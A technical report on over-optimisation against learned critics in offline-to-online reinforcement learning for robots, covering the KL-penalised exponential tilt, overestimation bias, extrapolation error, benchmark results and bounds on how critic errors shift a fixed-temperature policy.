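# Over-optimisation against a learned critic at a fixed temperature

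## Critics, base policies and the temperature that links them

Over-optimisation against a learned critic is a failure that occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a numerical reward. Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Training shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, but some of those estimates are too high. If the policy moves far enough towards these overestimated actions, the estimated reward keeps rising while the real reward stalls or falls. How far the policy moves depends largely on a number called the temperature, which in the simplest methods the designer picks before training and keeps fixed.

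### States, actions and the critic

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent (here, a simulated robot) is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The probabilities of each new state depend only on s and a. For a robot arm, the state might list the positions of the joints and of the objects on the table, and the action might be a small displacement of the gripper. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, the expected sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.995, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61 per cent as much as the same reward now.

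The critic, Q(s,a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The true value obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next action, averaged over what may happen. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, describe how actor-critic methods turn this recursion into a training procedure with two alternating phases. In the first, the program takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), draws a next action a′ from the current policy, and moves Q(s,a) towards the target

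r + γQ(s′,a′).

This is temporal-difference learning. In the second phase the program changes the policy so that the critic's average score for its actions goes up.

The target in the first phase includes the critic's own estimate of future return, which is called bootstrapping. This lets the critic learn from single steps, including those taken by another policy, without waiting for an episode to end. However, an error in Q(s′,a′) passes into Q(s,a). To keep the target from changing abruptly, programs usually compute it with a delayed copy of the critic. In *Q-Learning with Adjoint Matching*, Li and Levine (2026) move that copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current critic at each training step.

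### Offline data, then online practice

Collecting experience on a physical robot is slow, so much current work starts from existing data. In the offline phase, the program has a fixed dataset of recorded steps and cannot try anything out. The data may come from human demonstrations, earlier training runs or random exploration. In the online phase, the policy acts for itself, and its new steps join the old ones in a store called the replay buffer. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical schedule of 300,000 training steps of plain imitation of the dataset, followed by a million offline steps with a critic and half a million online. The first stage produces the base policy, written π₀ below.

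Nair and colleagues compared methods that do and don't limit how far a policy may move from the data while it maximises a learned critic's score. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs as prior data. Soft actor-critic, a standard method with no such limit, gained almost nothing from the offline phase. Starting it from a policy trained to imitate the data did not help much either, because performance dropped before it recovered. BEAR, which keeps the policy near the data, performed far better offline but then improved only slowly online, and a version with a looser constraint suffered a drop like soft actor-critic's. Nair and colleagues attributed the slow improvement to BEAR's poor statistical model of the incoming data, so the constraint was not the only cause. A designer still has to decide how far the policy may move from its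 starting point, which requires a measure of distance.

### The penalised objective and its solution

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single state, leaving s out of the notation,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

The divergence of the policy π from the base policy π₀ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If π always takes an action that π₀ takes a tenth of the time, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If π gives any probability to an action that π₀ never takes, the divergence is infinite.

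The objective then trades the critic's score against this divergence, at a price λ per unit:

maximise E_π[Q] − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π[Q] is the average of Q over the policy's actions. The solution has a closed form, and the quickest proof is to guess it and check. Let

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

The number Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Now write out the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from this candidate:

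KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[Q]/λ + log Z.

Multiply by λ and rearrange:

E_π[Q] − λ KL(π‖π₀) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, λ log Z does not depend on π, and the other term is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and every other policy scores lower by exactly λ times its divergence from π*. This argument is a special case of one that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, builds from the single fact that KL divergence is never negative. The more familiar derivation uses calculus. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and gets log π(a) = log π₀(a) + Q(a)/λ + constant, which is the same policy.

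That policy is the exponential tilt, which multiplies each action's base probability by exp(βQ) and renormalises, with β = 1/λ. In statistical physics the same formula is the Boltzmann distribution, with λ as the temperature and β as the inverse temperature. A large β means a low temperature and a small penalty for diverging from the base policy, so the tilt follows the critic closely. Dymetman traces the formula's use in control theory to work by Todorov in 2007 and Kappen in 2005, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

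Notation varies from paper to paper, sometimes confusingly. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η for the inverse temperature and 1/η for the weight on the divergence penalty. Li and Levine use τ for the inverse temperature, while Dymetman uses β for the penalty weight, which is λ in this report.

### Three actions at three temperatures

Suppose the base policy chooses among three actions in some state, and the critic gives its highest value to the action the base policy takes least often.

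| | Critic's value Q | β = 0 (base policy) | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Action B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Action C | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Average Q | | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| KL from base policy | | 0 | 0.02 | 1.69 |

At β = 1, action C has a weight of 0.1 × exp(0.8) ≈ 0.22. Dividing by the total of 1.45 gives a probability of about 0.15, so the policy stays close to the base policy. At β = 10, the policy mostly chooses C, though the base policy rarely does. The odds of C against A rise from 1 to 6 under the base policy to about 67 to 1. The calculation is the same whether or not 0.8 is C's true value.

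Only differences in Q matter, since adding a constant to all three values changes only Z. The scale of those differences matters a great deal. If every reward were ten times larger, β = 1 would produce the last column instead of the one before it. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the rewards and the discount factor. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) give a simulated four-legged "ant" a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal in a maze. For the large ant maze, Dong and colleagues run Li and Levine's method with γ = 0.995 and β = 10. If one action leads to the goal in 100 steps and another in 101, their true values differ by about 0.6, and at β = 10 the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the quicker one by roughly 430. A and C in the table also differ by 0.6, so β = 10 has much the same effect there.

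The tuned β for that method ranges from 1 to 30 across the ten groups of OGBench tasks. Li and Levine varied several settings of a close variant, including the number of critics and gradient clipping, and found that the temperature mattered most.

### From a budget to a temperature

Instead of penalising divergence, a designer can set a limit κ on it and maximise the average Q within that limit. This KL budget gives the same family of policies. Dong and colleagues prove that the tilted policy's divergence from the base policy never falls as β grows; its rate of increase is β times the variance of Q under the tilted policy. The divergence is zero at β = 0 and, unless all the values are equal, keeps rising towards a ceiling. In the table the ceiling is log 10 ≈ 2.3, the divergence of a policy that always takes C. For any budget below the ceiling, exactly one β makes the divergence equal to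 κ.

That tilt is also the best policy the budget allows. Take the λ that corresponds to it. By the identity above, any policy π whose divergence is at most κ satisfies

E_π[Q] = λ log Z + λ KL(π‖π₀) − λ KL(π‖π*) ≤ λ log Z + λκ,

and the tilt attains the right-hand side. A budget of 1.69 in the example is therefore the same instruction as λ = 0.1. A budget above 2.3 has no effect, and the policy simply takes C every time.

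The equivalence holds one state at a time. If a second state has the same base probabilities but values ten times as far apart, a fixed β = 1 gives a divergence of 0.02 in the first state and 1.69 in the second, whereas a fixed budget would require β to differ by a factor of ten. Li and Levine therefore write both the budget and the inverse temperature as functions of the state, but in practice use one number for every state. Other methods limit only the average divergence. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes advantage-weighted regression, which bounds the divergence averaged over the states in the data and then relaxes the bound into a penalty with a single multiplier. Dong and colleagues adjust λ during training to hold an average divergence at the budget.

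### The other temperature

Temperature has a different meaning in language model sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. A T below 1 concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a T above 1 spreads it more evenly. This involves no critic and does not change the model. Park and colleagues use temperature in this sense on a drawing task, dividing the policy's scores by 0.3 when it acts.

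In the exponential tilt, by contrast, the temperature controls the weight of an outside score. Tilting is equivalent to changing the decoding temperature only if that score is the logarithm of the base probability, in which case tilting with β is the same as decoding at T = 1/(1 + β). From here on, "temperature" means 1/β in the tilt, and a "fixed temperature" stays constant throughout training. The direction of the term is not consistent across papers. Park and colleagues also call a multiplier inside an exponential a temperature, although raising it gives the learned values more influence, as raising β does.

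### Flow policies

With three actions, one can compute the tilt by hand. But a robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, so Z becomes an integral over all such lists. The base policy also needs to represent several ways of doing the same thing. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve will tend to centre it on the obstacle.

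A flow policy handles this by starting at a random point in the space of actions and moving it in small steps until it becomes the action. At each step, a neural network called the velocity field takes the state, the current point and the time elapsed as input, and outputs the direction in which to move. Li and Levine and Dong and colleagues both use ten steps in their experiments. In training, the network is given a point on the straight line between a random noise point and a recorded action, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action. Different noise points then lead to different actions, some to the left of the obstacle and some to the right.

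Such a policy is easy to sample from, but it has no table of probabilities to reweight. Tilting it requires retraining the velocity field so that the samples come out in the right proportions. Li and Levine's Q-learning with Adjoint Matching (QAM) does this, as does Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching (TRQAM), the version by Dong and colleagues that adapts λ.

### Two sets of tasks

Most of the robot experiments on these methods use one of two simulated benchmarks. The first is OGBench. In its mazes, a policy controls either an ant with eight degrees of freedom or a humanoid with 21, and must learn both to walk and to find the way. In its manipulation tasks, a robot arm moves and stacks up to four cubes, operates objects in a scene with a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock and unlock things, or solves a puzzle in which each button flips the colour of itself and its neighbours.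 Park and colleagues designed the benchmark for policies that can reach any goal they are given, but it also has single-task versions with ordinary rewards. Li and Levine use 50 of these, five in each of ten domains, as do Dong and colleagues.

The OGBench data are task-agnostic. In the maze datasets, a noisy expert policy walks to one random goal after another; in the manipulation datasets, a script picks up random cubes or presses random buttons. A policy that imitates these data moves competently but towards no particular goal. Even when Park and colleagues gave an imitating policy a goal to reach, it succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts in the large ant maze, 1 per cent with two cubes and none on the four-by-four puzzle.

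The second benchmark, Robomimic, comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Three of its tasks matter here: lifting a small cube (lift), moving a drinks can from one bin to another (can), and fitting a square nut over a rod (square). People controlled the arm remotely to produce the data, and the reward records only whether the task was completed. Each task has one dataset of 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator and another of 300 by six operators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Dong and colleagues use the six-operator sets, which contain about 31,000 to 81,000 recorded steps, compared with one million to 100 million for the OGBench domains.

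Imitation alone already does well on Robomimic. In tests by Mandlekar and colleagues, plain imitation on the six-operator data reached success rates of 100 per cent on lift, 86 per cent on can and 53 per cent on square. BCQ and CQL, two established offline methods that train a critic, did not beat it on any of the three tasks, and on square they reached only 14 per cent and under 1 per cent respectively. Mandlekar and colleagues found this surprising, since BCQ had done well on machine-generated data, and left the explanation to future work. A policy that moves away from its base on Robomimic therefore risks losing a good deal of that success, while on most of OGBench it has to move away to succeed at all.

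## Where the critic's errors come from and why the policy finds them

A critic's random errors overrate some actions and underrate others. Even if these errors cancel out on average, they stop cancelling once a policy uses the estimates to choose actions. Training makes the highest-scoring actions more likely, and a disproportionate share of those are overrated.

### The highest of many estimates

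Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and the critic's estimate of each contains an independent error from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is unbiased, yet the highest of the ten averages 1.54σ. For n actions, the usual approximation is

σ√(2 ln n).

To derive it, let M be the highest of the errors X₁, …, Xₙ. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(tXᵢ)] = n exp(t²σ²/2).

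The first step holds because the exponential curves upwards, and the second because one term of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). The formula is therefore an upper limit, and it is loose when n is small.

| Number of actions | σ√(2 ln n) | Actual average of the highest error |
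|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18σ | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 4.86σ |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of actions but in direct proportion to σ. Going from ten actions to a thousand roughly doubles it, as does doubling σ. A region of actions where the critic is unreliable can therefore produce much larger overestimates than a greater number of actions that it scores accurately.

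An example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how the bias can reverse a decision. One action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten of these actions and the agent has tried each once, the best reward it has seen averages about 1.44, so the worse route looks much better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors from any source, not only random rewards, can push the maximum up, even when the estimates are correct on average.

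Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the problem in Q-learning, where the training target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′) and the maximum is over next actions a′. If n actions have equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, that is two-thirds of γε. The bias disappears if the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and smaller in games with few good moves. Robot control also has many actions that are about equally good, but neighbouring actions tend to share much of their error, so there are fewer independent errors than actions.

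Small biases matter because the true values along a path to a goal are close together. If the goal is worth 1 and lies L steps away, moving one step closer raises the value by only γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ. An overestimate larger than this can make the agent prefer the wrong state. For five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that learning a 10-step path requires ε below about 0.065, and a 60-step path below about 0.009, even with the most favourable γ. These figures assume the largest possible bias, so they are pessimistic. But in a simulated robot task with a maximum reward of 1, one of their networks often overestimated values by 10 or more.

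Most robot-learning methods move the policy in small steps along the critic's gradient instead of computing a maximum over all actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that this produces the same bias. Compare two small policy updates of equal size, one along the critic's gradient and one along the gradient of the true value. The critic scores the first at least as highly as the second, but the second's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic doesn't underrate the second on average, it cannot underrate the first, and will generally overrate it. The paper also measures the effect in DDPG, a gradient-based method, on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. On both, the critic's estimates, averaged over 10,000 states, were clearly higher than the returns from 1,000 episodes.

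### Actions missing from the data

A critic trained on a fixed dataset can also misjudge actions that the policy chooses but the dataset does not contain. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls these mistakes extrapolation error and traces them to three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the chosen action. The recorded outcomes of an action may be a poor sample of what could happen. And training gives most weight to steps that are common in the data, even though those steps may be rare under the new policy.

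The first cause is easiest to see when the critic is a table with one entry per state and action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset then finds the optimal values for a problem that differs from the real one. In that problem, each action's outcomes occur with the same frequencies as in the data, and any action missing from the data ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry. If that entry starts at 5, the action's value remains 5 throughout training.

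A neural network estimates the value of an unfamiliar action by extrapolating from similar examples, and the estimate may be too high or too low. So missing data need not produce overestimates on average, but they do produce larger errors for the policy to select from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the optimistic errors that maximisation picks out in any setting from the added risk, in offline learning, that the chosen action lies outside the dataset.

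Critics also make errors when states are missing from their training data. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to wipe handwriting off a board. When trained without human data, its critic overrated states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing. The robot's own attempts included few recoveries from such states, and adding human demonstrations of recovery brought the critic's estimates closer to actual progress.

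Besides poor coverage, a critic can be inaccurate because actions are hard to judge from images, and this alone can prevent the policy from learning. On Robomimic's square task, *OGPO* (2026) compared policies and critics that received either the simulator's state or camera images. The policy learned well when the critic received the state and failed when the critic received images, regardless of which input the policy received.

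### How an error grows through the targets

Bootstrapping can spread the error from one overrated action much more widely. In the earlier example, the critic assigned three actions values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose action C, rated 0.8, is really worth 0.2, and the dataset contains no example of it in this state. The base policy still gives it a probability of 0.10, because imitation doesn't reproduce the data exactly.

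At β = 10, the tilted policy takes C 86 per cent of the time. The critic's average score for it is 0.75, but the true average has fallen from 0.29 to 0.24. Suppose the dataset contains an earlier step that led to this state with no immediate reward. With γ = 0.995, that step's training target becomes 0.75 instead of the correct 0.24. The action recorded there now looks about 0.5 better than it is, so the policy shifts towards it. Its inflated value also enters the targets of the steps before it.

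The error can also return to C. The critic uses the same network weights for every state and action, so raising one value tends to raise others like it. Consider a simple model in which the policy always takes C, and each increase of 1 in the earlier action's value raises C's value by k. An initial error e in C's value then settles at e/(1 − γk) if γk is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise. With k = 0.9, an error of 0.6 becomes about 5.7.

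Even errors that do not amplify themselves add up over time. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger show that a critic's estimate equals the expected sum of future rewards plus the discounted errors remaining at each step. If every step adds an optimistic error of 0.01, the total error approaches 0.01/(1 − γ), or 2 when γ = 0.995.

More offline training does not solve this. The training loss measures how well the critic matches its targets on recorded steps, and no recorded step shows what happens after C in this state, so a critic can fit every target and still be wrong about C. Online, the policy would try C, get a lower return than the critic predicted, and add that experience to the replay buffer. *SMAC* (2026) describes such value errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome, either by keeping the policy near the data or by changing how they train the critic.

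Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two DDPG agents on the same stream of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted and generated the data, while the other only trained on it. After a million steps, the second agent had done much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first stayed stable. The two agents started with different weights, so they made different errors, and only the acting agent generated data about its own errors. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps from an expert soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates also diverged, and it failed to learn.

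Online practice helps only if it covers the actions that the critic overrates. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied TD-MPC2, which chooses its actions by planning ahead but trains its critic to evaluate a separate policy. The planner may never try the actions that this policy prefers. They compared the critic's estimates with returns from 100 episodes of the policy. The critic overestimated returns by 15 per cent on a hopping task with four action dimensions, 231 per cent on a dog-trotting task with 36, and 746 and 2,159 per cent on two humanoid tasks with 61. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of action dimensions may not explain the whole increase.

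The bias also appears on physical robots. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined HIL-SERL, a method in which a person can take over while the robot practises. On five manipulation tasks, the critic overrated the robot's poor actions, relative to the return that followed, by an average of 0.019 to 0.114. The proposed explanation is that bootstrapping carried the reward for eventual success back to the mistakes made before the person intervened. Every episode in the comparison ended in success after human help. The robot's own policy might have earned less, so the true overestimate may be larger.

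### Judging the policy with an independent critic

If the policy is exploiting the particular errors of its own critic, another critic with different errors should not overrate it in the same way. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), using data from a moderately skilled policy. They trained a new policy by alternating critic and policy updates, with a KL penalty, and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. For each copy, they trained a second critic from scratch on 1,000 new trajectories, the same amount of data as the original set. To estimate the true values, they took 1,000 state–action pairs from the original data and ran the saved policy three times from each.

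As training went on, the critic used in training developed a bias towards overestimation, while the independent critic became less accurate without developing that bias. Across 90 saved policies, the independent critic's mean squared error was higher when the policy's KL divergence from the data-collecting policy was higher. Distance from the data made the errors larger, and using the training critic to choose actions made that critic's errors mostly positive.

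This is strong evidence for the selection effect, though it comes from one dataset and is shown only in histograms. The independent critic had both new data and new weights, whereas the original critic kept its weights from one policy to the next, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reusing data from that of reusing weights.

A small grid experiment in the same paper uses no neural network. The top right corner of a 15-by-15 grid gives a reward of 1, while actions along the left and bottom walls give noisy rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The effect of every move is given, so the program estimates only the rewards, from 100 recorded trajectories of 100 steps each. It improves the policy with the exponential tilt at β = 10. The first update produced the best policy. Later updates reused the same reward estimates, and the overestimates from a few wall cells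 spread across the grid.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain this by treating the errors as a second set of rewards. If the same dataset always produces the same error at each state and action, the critic's estimate is the true value plus the discounted sum of the errors that the policy will encounter. Each update can then move the policy toward both higher true rewards and larger errors in its favour. The true rewards may dominate in a low-dimensional problem with good data, but the errors can outweigh them far from the data.

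Repeated updates can also work better than a single one. The original grid data came from a policy that mixed optimal moves with random ones. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues replaced the optimal moves with moves towards the noisy walls, several updates did much better than one. The new data gave more accurate estimates of the walls' rewards, and the data-collecting policy reached the good corner less often, so a single update had less useful information. Results on the robot benchmarks were also mixed. On one Hopper dataset from a moderately skilled policy, a single update scored 83.3 and continual updates scored 54.2. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, continual updates scored 16.3 and a single update scored 6.9.

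### Searching the whole action space

The damage also depends on how widely a method searches for high scores. *Policy Agnostic RL* (Mark, Gao and colleagues, 2024) normally draws 32 actions from the current policy, keeps the ten with the highest scores and improves each with up to ten small steps along the critic's gradient. For comparison, the paper replaces this procedure with the cross-entropy method, which starts with random actions, keeps those with the highest scores, fits a bell curve to them, draws new actions from the curve and repeats. This search can reach actions far from any in the data.

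In one set of tests, a simulated robot arm performs four jobs in a kitchen. The rewards are shifted so that the highest possible reward at any step is zero, so no true return can be positive. With a regression critic, which predicts a single number, the search still found actions with large positive predicted values.

A distributional critic predicts probabilities over a fixed range of values, which limits how high its estimates can rise. Even so, at the start of online practice its predictions were much higher than the returns that the chosen actions achieved, and also higher than its predictions later in training, when the robot performed far better. It overestimated less than the regression critic, but Mark and colleagues tested the two critics on different datasets. The distributional critic's dataset was 37 times smaller and contained only complete demonstrations, so the difference may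 not be due to the critic alone.

After offline training, the cross-entropy search scored at or near zero on every task tested, while the usual procedure scored 59 and 78 out of 100 on the two kitchen datasets. The search scored this low even though its critic was trained with Cal-QL, which pushes down the values of actions outside the data. Online training improved the search's scores, but they stayed well below those of the usual procedure.

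Starting the search from an imitation policy instead of random actions reduced the gap. On one of the kitchen datasets, this version soon caught up during online practice. On CALVIN, a tabletop task with camera images and varied human data, the usual procedure still did 172 per cent better. Mark and colleagues suspect the bell curve was part of the cause, since it can average two good actions into a bad one.

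### Error size and performance

A policy can perform well even when its critic greatly overestimates returns. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured the gap between estimated and achieved returns from 1,000 random states. They compared TD3BC, which adds an imitation term to the policy's objective, with TD3PA, their modification that favours actions on which two critics agree. The table shows their measurements alongside the benchmark scores.

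| Dataset | TD3BC: value error | TD3BC: score | TD3PA: value error | TD3PA: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 132.9 | 48.3 | 17.5 | 46.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 341.4 | 90.7 | 16.4 | 92.1 |
| AntMaze, medium | 110.1 | 10.6 | 79.4 | 87.4 |
| AntMaze, large | 110.9 | 0.2 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

On HalfCheetah, TD3PA reduced the critic's error by 87 to 95 per cent with almost no effect on the score. In the mazes it reduced the error by only 28 to 42 per cent, but the score rose greatly. TD3PA also changes how the policy trains, so the more accurate critic may not fully explain the better scores.

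The mismatch may arise partly because the exponential tilt depends only on differences between actions' values. Overrating every action in a state by 100 does not change the policy there, but overrating one bad action by 1 may be enough to make the policy choose it. An average error does not distinguish between these cases. Errors that differ between actions matter especially in mazes, because the true values of good and slightly worse moves are close.

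## How the exponential tilt turns a value error into a policy change

In the three-action example, the critic rated action C at 0.8 when its true value was 0.2. At β = 10, a policy tilted by the true values would choose C about 1.5 per cent of the time, while the policy tilted by the critic chooses it 86 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a change can be, and call the effect "exponential amplification of critic errors". That description is accurate only for the probability of a rare action, which an error can multiply exponentially. The worst-case change in the policy as a whole is roughly proportional to the error while the error is small, and levels off as the error grows.

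### Lemma 1 and its proof

The overall change needs a measure. The total variation distance between two policies p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. With a finite number of actions, it equals

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|.

The factor of one half corrects for double counting, since any probability that some actions gain is lost by others. The distance is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. In the example, C gains 84 percentage points from A and B, so the total variation is 0.84.

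Now take a single state. Let p be the tilt that uses the true values and q the tilt that uses the critic, with the same base policy and the same β. Let δ(a) be the critic's error for action a, meaning its estimate minus the true value, and suppose that no error is larger than ε in either direction. Lemma 1 of Dong and colleagues gives two limits:

KL(p‖q) ≤ 2βε

TV(p, q) ≤ ½(exp(2βε) − 1).

The proof compares the two policies one action at a time. The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

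q(a)/p(a) = exp(βδ(a)) / M, with M = Σₐ p(a) exp(βδ(a)).

So q is the correct policy p tilted towards the critic's errors. Since δ(a) lies between −ε and ε, the numerator lies between exp(−βε) and exp(βε). M is an average of such numerators, so it has the same bounds. The ratio q(a)/p(a) therefore lies between exp(−2βε) and exp(2βε).

Both parts of the lemma follow from this. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(a)/q(a)) under p, and each logarithm is at most 2βε, so the average is too. For total variation, each difference |q(a) − p(a)| is at most (exp(2βε) − 1) p(a). Summing over actions and halving gives the second bound. The same proof covers continuous actions, with integrals in place of sums.

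The lemma compares two exact tilts, so it applies to the policy that QAM would reach if training succeeded perfectly, but it doesn't describe training itself. Dong and colleagues still treat a collapse of QAM on Robomimic as an empirical case of the same problem, and the project's web page calls fixed-temperature guidance "fundamentally fragile".

### The exponential bound soon exceeds 1

Total variation cannot exceed 1. The lemma's bound reaches 1 when exp(2βε) = 3, or βε ≈ 0.55, and gives no information beyond that point. Below it, the bound is less than 2βε and fairly close to linear. The exponential grows steeply only where the bound is already above 1, so that growth does not correspond to any further change in total variation.

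That range includes most practical cases. At β = 10, QAM's setting for the large ant maze, the limit becomes useless once the critic is wrong by more than 0.055 about any action. True values in that maze run from −200 to 0, so few critics could be that accurate for every possible action. On the four-by-four puzzle, where the tuned β is 30, the limit is useful only up to ε = 0.018. The tuned β is much lower on Robomimic, at 1 for lift, 0.3 for can and 0.1 for square, so the limit stays useful for errors up to 0.55, 1.8 and 5.5 respectively.

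The exponential enters in the last step of the proof, which allows every action's probability to grow by the largest possible factor. That cannot happen, because the probabilities still have to add up to one. It is just as valid to count only the actions that lose probability, since their total loss also equals the total variation. No action keeps less than a fraction exp(−2βε) of its probability, so

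TV(p, q) ≤ 1 − exp(−2βε).

This bound uses the same ratios as the lemma's bound, but it levels off at 1 instead of growing indefinitely. For very small errors it is about twice as large as the lemma's bound, so neither is the best available.

### Tighter limits on the whole policy

In any single state, the values of log(q(a)/p(a)) all lie in an interval of length 2βε, half the length the proof allows. Each value equals βδ(a) − log M, where βδ(a) varies by at most 2βε between actions and log M is the same for every action. One action's probability therefore cannot grow by a factor of exp(2βε) while another's shrinks by the same factor, even though the proof's bound permits this.

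We can turn this into a limit on total variation by considering the odds of any set of actions, which are the probability of choosing an action in the set divided by the probability of choosing one outside it. The critic's errors multiply the weight of each action in the set by at most exp(βε), and the weight of each action outside it by at least exp(−βε). So the odds grow by a factor of at most exp(2βε), and their logarithm rises by at most 2βε.

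Plotted against the log-odds, probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero, where the probability is one half. A rise of 2βε therefore changes the probability most if it runs from −βε to βε. The change is then

1/(1 + exp(−βε)) − 1/(1 + exp(βε)) = tanh(βε/2).

No set of actions can gain more than this, so TV(p, q) ≤ tanh(βε/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove the general version, which says that the total variation between any two probability distributions is at most tanh(H/4) if their log-ratios span an interval of length H. Here H is at most 2βε.

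Cohen and Fausti also show that some pairs of distributions reach the limit, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions. Two actions are enough to reach it. Suppose the correct policy takes the first action 27 per cent of the time, and β = 10. If the critic overrates that action by 0.1 and underrates the other by 0.1, the first action's share rises to 73 per cent, a change of 0.46, which is tanh(0.5).

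For KL divergence, the tighter limit comes from Hoeffding's lemma. If a random quantity X always lies in an interval of length L, then

E[exp(−X)] ≤ exp(−E[X] + L²/8).

Draw an action from p and let X = log(p(a)/q(a)). The average of X is KL(p‖q). The average of exp(−X) is Σₐ p(a) × q(a)/p(a), which is just the sum of q's probabilities, or 1. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ exp(−KL(p‖q) + L²/8), so the divergence is at most L²/8. With L = 2βε,

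KL(p‖q) ≤ (βε)²/2.

This argument comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) presents it as a simplified version of a proof in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (Cesar and Rogers, 2020). The exponential mechanism picks an option at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This is an exponential tilt in which every option has the same base probability. Adding or removing one person's data changes the scores slightly, and the privacy guarantee limits how much the choice probabilities can change as a result. A critic's error also changes the scores slightly, so the same mathematics applies. The older privacy analysis used only the limits on each ratio, as Lemma 1 does, and gave a bound four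 times as large.

The new KL limit is far better than the lemma's for small errors but worse for large ones, since (βε)²/2 exceeds 2βε once βε passes 4. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculate the exact worst case for log-ratios in an interval of length L:

L/(exp(L) − 1) + log((exp(L) − 1)/L) − 1.

The table uses L = 2βε.

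| βε | TV: Lemma 1 | TV: tanh(βε/2) | KL: Lemma 1 | KL: (βε)²/2 | KL: exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 3.19 | 0.46 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 0.76 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 |
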